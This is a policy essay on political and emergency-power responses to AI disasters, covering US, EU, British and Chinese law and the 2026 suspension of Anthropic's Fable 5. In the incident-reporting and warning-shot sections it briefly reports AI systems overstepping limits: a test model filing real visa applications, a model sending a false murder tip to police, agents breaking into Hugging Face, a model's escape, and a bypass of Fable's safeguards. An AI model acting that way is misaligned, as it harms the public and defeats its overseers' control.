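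The closest thing to a forecast of the political response comes from a 2023 workshop that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave a 30 percent chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, compared with 10 percent otherwise. The exact numbers are weak evidence because only five or six people answered a typical question. The workshop also defined a catastrophe loosely, counting any disaster that prompted a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly.

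Other forecasts suggest how likely regulation is without an attack. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the final crowd forecast was a 1 percent chance of a substantive AI law before 2026, and none passed. In a related question in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025), the forecast was a 25 percent chance of compulsory federal safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. If spread evenly over time, that is about one in eight over 18 months. The question also counted regulations and executive orders, so the chance of a new law should be lower.

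### An illustrative forecast

Suppose an attack kills several hundred people in the United States, and the question is whether Congress will enact a binding law on AI developers or models within 18 months. A DNA screening law would not count. Assume a 50 percent chance that AI's part becomes public within six months. If it does, Congress passes an AI law in 40 percent of cases, and if it doesn't, in 10 percent. The overall chance is:

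0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25 percent

The 10 percent is close to existing forecasts without an attack. The 40 percent is mostly a judgement. It implies a fourfold increase, somewhat more than the threefold increase in the Metaculus workshop, because hundreds of deaths would be far worse than the minimum the workshop required. The next table shows the effect of changing each of the three numbers separately, then all together.

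| Assumption | Low value | Chance of an AI law | High value | Chance of an AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part becomes public | 20% | 16% | 80% | 34% |
| AI law follows if it does | 20% | 15% | 60% | 35% |
| AI law follows if it does not | 2% | 21% | 20% | 30% |
| All three together | Low values above | 6% | High values above | 52% |

If AI's role in the attack stays unknown, it will have the same political effect as a catastrophe unrelated to AI, and may crowd out AI bills. Lowering the estimate for this case from 10 to 5 percent would reduce the overall chance from 25 to about 23 percent.

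A DNA screening law needs a separate forecast, since Congress could pass it without knowing anything about the attacker's use of AI. Given the existing bills and the support from industry, a 60 percent chance of passage within 18 months seems reasonable. That would make it more than twice as likely as an AI law, even though AI might be the reason the attack succeeded.

These numbers describe one imagined attack. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that probabilities for AI disasters are especially weak because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They recommend that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and cost, much as the US government asks insurers to price an imagined car bomb in Atlanta. An analyst could use the same method for political forecasts, asking people who did not write the scenarios to estimate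 the response to each.

Even two scenarios are more informative than the average. Suppose police have an even chance of identifying the attacker within days, and AI's part in the attack has a 90 percent chance of becoming public within six months if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. The average chance of it becoming public is still 50 percent, but the chance of an AI law is 37 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Within about a week of the attack, an analyst would know which case applied, well before Congress had to vote.

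## Foreseeing the use of emergency powers over AI

Congress might take 18 months to pass an AI law after an attack, if it passes one at all, but the president could act the same day. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department and within hours shut off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

Executives can act before legislatures because one official can sign an order under existing law without a vote. They also see classified intelligence before most legislators do. A leader who opposes permanent regulation may still issue an order, since he can withdraw it later without anyone's approval. President Trump's opposition to binding AI laws is therefore weak evidence of what his administration would do in an emergency.

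An American president can't do whatever an emergency seems to require. President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do it. A forecast should therefore start with the emergency powers Congress has already granted, meaning legal authority to act without the usual legislative steps once an emergency exists. It should also include a few permanent powers that can be used just as quickly.

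### What American law allows

| Law | Trigger | Possible use over AI | Main limits | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares a national emergency | None directly, but a declaration unlocks powers in more than 100 other laws | The president must name the laws he is using; Congress can vote to end the emergency, but he can veto that | One year, renewable without limit |
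| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, largely from abroad | Blocking foreigners' dealings with AI companies, or American investment in foreign ones | Needs a foreign interest; exempts "informational materials" | When the emergency ends |
| Defense Production Act, or DPA (1950) | The president finds that national defence requires it | Putting government orders for chips or computing first; funding factories; demanding information | Extra findings before controlling a civilian market | Probably 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it |
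| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | War or a threat of war for wired networks; other emergencies for radio | Perhaps closing or taking over the networks that connect data centres | Owners get compensation; no president has used it on the internet | For wired networks, six months after the war or threat ends |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Officials judge that an export threatens national security | Requiring a licence to send chips or model weights abroad | The transaction has to count as an export | None |

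The Supreme Court weakened IEEPA in February 2026, ruling 6 to 3 that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. The government can still use the act to block foreigners' property and transactions. But the ruling suggests that judges would be sceptical if the government claimed that the same general wording gave it a new power over AI models.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that American sanctions on Russia, which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already cover some cloud services. The act might therefore also apply when foreigners use a model over the internet. A company would probably reply that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, like books or films, which the act exempts.

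The Defense Production Act gives the government more direct control over chips and data centres. A supplier has to fulfil a "rated" government order before its other customers' orders. The act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government can invoke it for a pandemic or a cyberattack as well as for a war.

Congress must periodically renew most of the DPA, and sometimes it is late. After a lapse in the autumn of 2025, it extended the act to January 2026 and then to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). During the lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, though they could arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains.

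The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of a stopgap spending law (2026) included another extension. Trump signed the law on 2 September, and its general end date is 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If a catastrophe happened during a lapse, the president would have to use another law or wait for Congress.

### The reporting duty of 2023

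President Biden used the DPA to supervise AI companies without declaring a new emergency. Section 4.2 of his *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, October 2023) required companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, how they protected the models' weights, and what their safety tests had found. This initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

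Companies had to report but did not need permission to train or release anything. Critics argued that Congress intended the DPA for military supply, not routine supervision of software. Supporters could point to the act's broad power to collect information about industry. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order and ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

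### The threat to compel Anthropic

In February 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force the company to remove these limits, and to label it a "supply chain risk". Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated its maker as a danger. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the statement and describes the dispute as a flashpoint over surveillance.

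The department chose the label, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) called the label legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The government's legal case under the DPA would also have been uncertain. A rated order can put the army ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, but it is much less clear that it can make the company retrain a model or change the conditions of use. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, so Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could have replied that a supplier can't use its terms to decide how the armed forces operate.

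### The June order and the suspension of Fable 5

Trump's order on advanced AI, signed on 2 June 2026, was much milder. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

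Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the pre-release review of hacking abilities. Developers can also work with the government to choose a model's first outside users. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the system as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutions.

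Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. Officials can still require licences where other laws allow it, because another provision leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used existing export law to require a licence.

The letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone.

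The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad.

The letter's legal grounds were a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence and the 2018 act's section on interim controls for emerging technology. The regulation applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the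 act requires for emerging technology.

It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

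The government could argue that a foreign rival might ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which would transfer some of the technology. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. The second argument would fit a ban on particular answers better than a ban on the whole model. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

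The letter gave a different reason from the one the government's side gave in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

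Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But the government did not publish its evidence, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. So the order is hard to defend as a consistent safety rule, even if the officials' concern was genuine.

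Later in June, the government let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On the same day, another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government obtained concessions from one company, and perhaps a second, without a new law or a final court ruling.

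### Powers in the EU, Britain and China

The EU can remove a dangerous model without an emergency. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power has no expiry date, but the Commission has to follow a legal procedure and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

EU governments have separate powers for economic emergencies. Under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they can adopt measures by majority vote without the European Parliament's consent. They used this power in 2022 to limit electricity producers' revenues. In a chip shortage, they can also activate a crisis stage under the EU Chips Act, which lets the Commission require some chip makers to put essential orders first. These powers are better suited to dealing with shortages than to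 stopping an AI model.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and the disruption of energy supplies or communications. In such an emergency, ministers can make almost any rule that Parliament could make, which could include rules to close or take over a data centre. The rules must be necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and expire after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

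No British government has used these powers, even during COVID-19. Ministers relied on an older public health law and a new Coronavirus Act, which gave Parliament less regular control. A strict emergency law may therefore do little to restrain a government that can choose a looser one.

China has gone furthest in listing AI among possible emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines from a national standards committee apply the same phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

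These guidelines recommend automated monitoring of users' prompts and the model's responses. Chinese developers of many public chatbots also have to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues find that most of the rules concern content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want developers to commit beforehand to specific safety measures for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

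Formal triggers are less useful for forecasting in China because the authorities can order a company to withdraw a model without declaring an emergency, and courts are unlikely to stop them.

### Halting, directing and speeding up AI

The same law can slow AI down or speed it up. Officials could use the DPA to fund a chip factory, then use it again to claim the factory's output for the army. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. For exceptional reasons of public security or health, they can also allow the use of a high-risk system before it has passed the usual checks.

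An unrelated war or pandemic is more likely to lead governments to direct AI or speed it up than to halt it. The US government has recently used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to increase supplies of what it needed. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that presidents have used the act to respond to COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and to increase energy and mineral production. In October 2026, with the Iran conflict still limiting energy shipments, Trump invoked it to fund oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

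Governments may not need to compel anyone to provide computing power in a pandemic. In March 2020, the White House, IBM and other partners offered researchers free time on supercomputers to study the virus. But in a war, the armed forces might need more computing power than volunteers could supply in time.

A rated order can slow commercial AI even if nobody is worried about safety. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the army claims 30,000 of them. If the work spreads evenly across the remaining 70,000, training will take 90 ÷ 0.7, or about 129 days. The total amount of AI work would be the same, but more of it would be military, which is one form securitisation could take.

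A halt is more likely if officials blame AI for the disaster or fear that an enemy will use a particular model. A war could therefore lead the government to issue both kinds of order at once, taking more computing power for its own forces and cutting off foreign users. The Fable letter is a precedent for the cutoff, because its stated purpose was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence.

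### Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government in the United States grows quickly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have reached. He called this a ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. In his account, agencies and the businesses that benefit from them resist cuts, and people get used to a larger role for government.

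Critics reply that the American government would have grown anyway as the country became richer and voters wanted pensions and health care. In 1993 the economist Randall Holcombe looked for ratchets in federal spending and concluded that they did not explain its growth over the century. His finding is a serious problem for Higgs's thesis if the thesis is about money, but Higgs was mainly interested in the range of things that government claims authority to do. Spending is a poor measure of that range, since the government can use its authority through a one-page export letter that costs almost nothing.

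The DPA's history offers some evidence for both sides. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and presidents now use this Korean War law for minerals and energy. Yet Congress let four of its seven original parts expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and control wages and prices. It also let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the entire Gulf War.

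The record from COVID-19 is similarly mixed:

| Measure | Began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | March 2020 | Ended in April 2023, after Congress voted to end it |
| Rapid expulsion of migrants from the US on health grounds | March 2020 | Ended in May 2023 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | March 2020 | Most temporary powers had expired by March 2022 |
| Hungary's emergency rule by decree | March 2020 | Stopped and resumed in 2020; a new emergency over the war in Ukraine replaced it in May 2022 |

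All four lasted longer than the first wave of the disease, but most ended. Some American states limited their governors' emergency powers, which is the opposite of a ratchet effect. Hungary is the clearest case of powers surviving, because the government used a second emergency to justify them before the first had formally ended.

Hungary may be part of a wider pattern. In *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The declarations may not have caused all of the difference, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be quicker to declare emergencies.

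The government can also keep citing an emergency to release money long after declaring it. OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* records that the White House budget office moved DPA money to the Energy Department in 2026, partly on the basis of an energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025.

Neither of the main American interventions in AI has lasted that long. Biden's reporting duty ended with a change of president, and the Fable suspension ended after 18 days. The National Security Agency's testing system might last longer, because it has staff and a continuing task, and companies may come to want its approval. One way to predict whether an emergency measure will survive is to ask who would lose if it ended.

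### Speed against concentrated control

The argument for emergency powers is strongest when a delay could cause harm that can't be reversed. If a company is about to release model weights that would help people make a biological weapon, an ordinary rule with public consultation could take months, and nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A government may also have intelligence about an attack that it can't share with the public or even with the company.

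But officials who act quickly can misjudge the facts, and a broad order can make the danger worse. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's flaws. The four House members pointed out that businesses and public agencies use such models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Those that relied on Fable lost access to it for 18 days.

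Officials can also use these powers to reward friends and punish opponents. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Fable order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it easier to suspect that the order was revenge. Less than two weeks before the November election, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was going to projects Republicans supported. With AI, the government could also decide which companies and agencies may use the most capable systems, while keeping access for itself.

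Several proposals would keep the power to act but make it harder to abuse. Anthropic wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei has argued for outside assessment of a model before the government blocks it, with protection against political favouritism. AI companies benefit from rules that make it harder to stop their products, but Rozenshtein, who has no such stake, also wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

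Those standards might cover what House members asked about: whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, whether it had given the company a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before it lifted the order. A company that knew these things could answer an accusation much more easily.

Time limits are the other common proposal. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit some DPA controls over civilian markets to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president personally justified it to Congress. The ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would end most national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

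Neither limit would have affected the Fable order, which ended in 18 days. A useful limit for AI would have to be much shorter, perhaps the seven days that British ministers get before Parliament must approve their emergency rules. Under a seven-day limit, the government could still have shut off Fable on the Friday evening, but by 19 June it would have had to show its evidence to a judge or an independent panel.

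## Preparing proposals before a disaster

A seven-day limit on emergency orders would restrain a president only if Congress had enacted it before the emergency. Many of the proposals that officials and advocates might want after a disaster also take months to write, and the people who could write them will be busy then. If people blame AI for the disaster, legislators will look for a proposal about AI, so officials and advocates need to have a good one ready. If AI had no part in the disaster, they have the more modest goal of keeping existing work on AI going while legislators deal with something else.

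### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments draft in quiet times and keep until a crisis makes them politically possible. It says such an agreement needs three things:

- Governments settle the core beforehand, including the scope, the main obligations, the wording and a general plan for compliance.
- The rest is adjustable. The agreement consists of modules, so negotiators can use the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later.
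- The people who will carry it out are ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

One module of an AI proposal might require governments to warn each other when a developer loses control of a model, and another might restrict the publication of model weights. After a power grid failure, governments could adopt the warning requirement without arguing about the restrictions on weights.

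Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. These gases had replaced the ones destroying the ozone layer but turned out to warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on it, and informal talks alongside the official ones let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

The 2016 example is good evidence that a draft saves time once governments want an agreement. But no disaster brought them together then, so it doesn't show that a crisis would make them want one. After the Fukushima disaster, governments had a draft amendment, but it failed because they disagreed.

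Chatham House also suggests agreeing on a text first and leaving enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. This makes it easier to begin but leaves the hardest parts unresolved, and the WHO's Pandemic Agreement stalled over an annex that its negotiators had postponed. A draft is probably not ready if it doesn't specify who may inspect whom.

American laws also show the advantage of drafting early. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter article by gabsherm, traces the 2008 bank rescue to a short Treasury proposal. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a government body, published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. In these cases the winning proposal came from inside government, so an outside group needs both a draft and congressional staff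 who know and trust the group. The draft may go unused if no legislator has agreed to sponsor it.

### Reporting incidents

Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems fail. Compulsory incident reports would give officials some of this information before a disaster, and would later show investigators what the developer had already known.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one online. Nobody had hacked anything, so this was not an ordinary cyber incident.

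The voluntary practices that federal agencies published that month include a definition that seems to fit. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's controls, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident.

A House bill from 25 June, by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of some AI models to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting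 Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

A reporting law can fail if nobody notices the incident. An Anthropic model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Hoefer notes that the company detected it only in late September. Moran's seven days would have started then. The law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor their models, and each report should give the dates of the incident and its discovery. A long gap between them would show that monitoring is poor.

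Companies may also write vague reports, because a candid one could help a prosecutor or someone suing them. American aviation rules partly solve this problem. Federal law bars the use of the accident board's reports in lawsuits for damages, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly protect reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for actual harm.

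*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines reporting in nine other industries and considers both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but make reports of near misses voluntary. This would keep the number of compulsory reports manageable, but Anthropic would not have had to report the visa applications.

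*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes nuclear power, aviation and biological research as its models, and covers AI systems after deployment. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applies only after deployment might have missed the breach.

Reports to the government also differ from warnings between companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and may therefore design schemes that do none of them well. Leading developers already have a voluntary agreement to share information on flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement.

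### Investigators who can get the records

A dispute over AI's part in a disaster will last longer if nobody can obtain the developer's records. Legislators can choose investigators in advance and give them the legal power to obtain those records. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 2026) reported that the idea has some support in both parties.

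Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents. An attacker who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack might not have hacked anything, so the board could lack authority to investigate. Investigators' authority should depend on whether AI was involved, not on the kind of harm.

The United States already had a board for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could not compel companies to give evidence. A think-tank expert told Congress that subpoena power would help when companies profit from withholding information, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper also reported that conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because specialists move between government and industry.

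President Trump dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025, and that May four Democratic senators asked the government to restore it, according to MLex's *Democratic US senators call on DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025). If a president can dismiss a board's members at will, the board may not exist when a disaster comes. Vacant seats and the lack of a separate budget would be early signs of this risk.

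In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body that will assess the causes of AI incidents. It will rely partly on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This may allow the caucus to brief Congress quickly, but it can't force a company to hand over its logs.

Chatham House recommends joint investigations of disasters that cross borders. It cites Britain and the EU, which together attributed a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024. A joint finding would probably persuade allies more than rivals.

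### Automatic triggers and expiry dates

A trigger is a condition written into law that starts a duty or a power without a new vote. Chatham House wants governments to have contingency powers that begin under defined conditions and that courts can check, such as powers to demand data quickly or restrict a system temporarily. It also proposes international "red lines". Crossing one would start a set procedure, such as reporting a threat from biological weapons designed with AI.

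The EU's AI Act contains a simple trigger. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed threshold goes out of date.

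A trigger based on what a model does would follow the danger more closely but could produce many false alarms. Suppose developers report 510 incidents in a year, and 10 of them reveal a serious danger. A trigger that catches 90 percent of the serious incidents and wrongly reacts to 5 percent of the others will go off 34 times, nine for serious incidents and 25 for others. Companies would soon persuade legislators to repeal a trigger that shut down a model each time, but few would object to one that only required them to preserve their logs for 90 days. The automatic response should therefore be easy to comply with, and an official who orders a shutdown should have to give reasons.

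An automatic trigger can also fail because someone has to certify that the condition exists and doesn't want to, even when an event plainly meets the trigger's terms.

Review and expiry clauses limit the damage if a hasty law turns out badly. The Treasury's power to buy assets under the 2008 bank rescue ended in October 2010, after one extension. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the three-year block on state laws proposed by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would also have lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

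But expiry can also remove a law that both parties support. A 2015 act protecting companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed in October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An independent review before the expiry date would help legislators decide whether to renew a law. If nobody has started the review by the final year, Congress may renew the law without examining it or let it lapse by accident.

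### Keeping AI work going through an unrelated crisis

Attention that an issue loses in a crisis seldom returns later, so after an unrelated catastrophe it helps to have AI work that does not depend on fresh attention. Four kinds of preparation could help:

| Preparation | How it can fail | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attach AI provisions to a bill that must pass | Negotiators remove them, or the whole bill stalls | The relevant committee chairs have not agreed |
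| Move work to agencies and states | The president stops the agency, or Congress overrides the states | Staff cuts, or a pre-emption clause in another bill |
| Put deadlines into law beforehand | Legislators postpone them, or officials miss them | Unfinished standards and requests for more time |
| Point out true links to the crisis | Sponsors stretch the link too far | Experts on the crisis do not support the claim |

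American chip legislation shows how prepared bills can be attached to a larger one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, the last committee chair whose consent was needed had agreed to put three bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill. The three bills had been in preparation for months, and negotiators changed them little. A similar measure failed the year before, when Nvidia and the White House lobbied to remove it.

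A war can delay the defence bill. The House version includes a programme for tracking AI incidents in the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. But in July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, and their leader cited military action against Iran as well as the cost. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so delay is more likely than failure, but a sponsor would be wise to have in mind a second bill that could carry the proposal.

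Congress can also consider a large proposal in parts. Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the disputed safety rules, was in another committee and had not yet had a hearing. Splitting a proposal may therefore advance only the parts that are easy to pass.

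States can act while Congress is occupied. After the November election, Democrats held 30 governorships and full control of six more states than before. But the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026). States would also be poor substitutes for Congress in a pandemic, because they run most of the public health response.

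A legal deadline forces legislators to revisit an issue, but they may simply postpone the deadline, as the EU did with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Agencies can also miss deadlines. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rules under the 2022 incident-reporting law. A deadline is stronger if missing it has a consequence, such as a basic version of the rule taking effect automatically.

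The fourth preparation is to work out which AI proposals are relevant to a pandemic, a war or a financial crash. In a war, for example, there is a real case for protecting model weights from theft by an enemy.

Critics object that advocates who link every crisis to AI will lose credibility, and they are probably right when the links are weak. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent, presumably because people took warnings less seriously. Speeches in Congress differ from tornado warnings, partly because legislators have staff who can check the claims. Still, people who have heard several poor arguments about AI may not listen to the next one.

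The objection does not apply to true links between a disaster and a proposal, if advocates state them accurately. One test is whether an expert on the crisis with no interest in AI would agree that the rule could have reduced the harm. A rule on AI tools for designing pathogens would have failed that test during COVID-19. Its sponsor could have said so and argued that the rule might prevent a different pandemic. When there is no link, advocates do better to defend the bill on its ordinary merits, as sponsors did for most of the German proposals during the pandemic.

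### Whether to rely on warning shots

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only through a crisis, though they do not claim that crises are desirable. The history of the nuclear conventions supports their view, since the United States tried and failed to get one of them before Chernobyl. Some people who worry about AI go further and expect a warning shot to create most of the political support for regulation, because they think governments act only after harm.

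The claim is too strong as a general rule. The EU's AI Act and Washington's interest in AI after ChatGPT's release both came without a disaster. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for genetic engineering before any known accident. Gabsherm doubts that AI researchers could easily do the same, because their companies compete and keep findings secret. The claim is more accurate for binding worldwide rules than for what a willing government can do at home.

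Others reply that people don't see why an event matters if they weren't prepared for it. The escape of Claude Mythos Preview, which drew little reaction, may be an example. Someone who has never heard why an escape might matter sees only a software fault that the company has fixed. On this view, advocates have to explain the danger before the event, as they would even if they expected no disaster.

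The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that the term "warning shot" is circular. Gwern was discussing Sydney, the persona in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. In a warning shot, nothing terrible has happened yet, so Gwern argues that calling an event one is a judgment, and the same event can look like a narrow escape to one person and a funny bug to another. People who promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to do so after an event that convinces them the risk is serious.

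Gwern is right about how people often use the term, but they can avoid circularity by saying beforehand what would count. The federal definition of a control incident is a start, because an agent's action can qualify even if it harms nobody. A legislator could promise to vote for compulsory testing if independent investigators confirmed two such incidents in a year. Few politicians would make that promise, but a law that made testing compulsory under the same condition could have the same effect without depending on anyone to keep their word.

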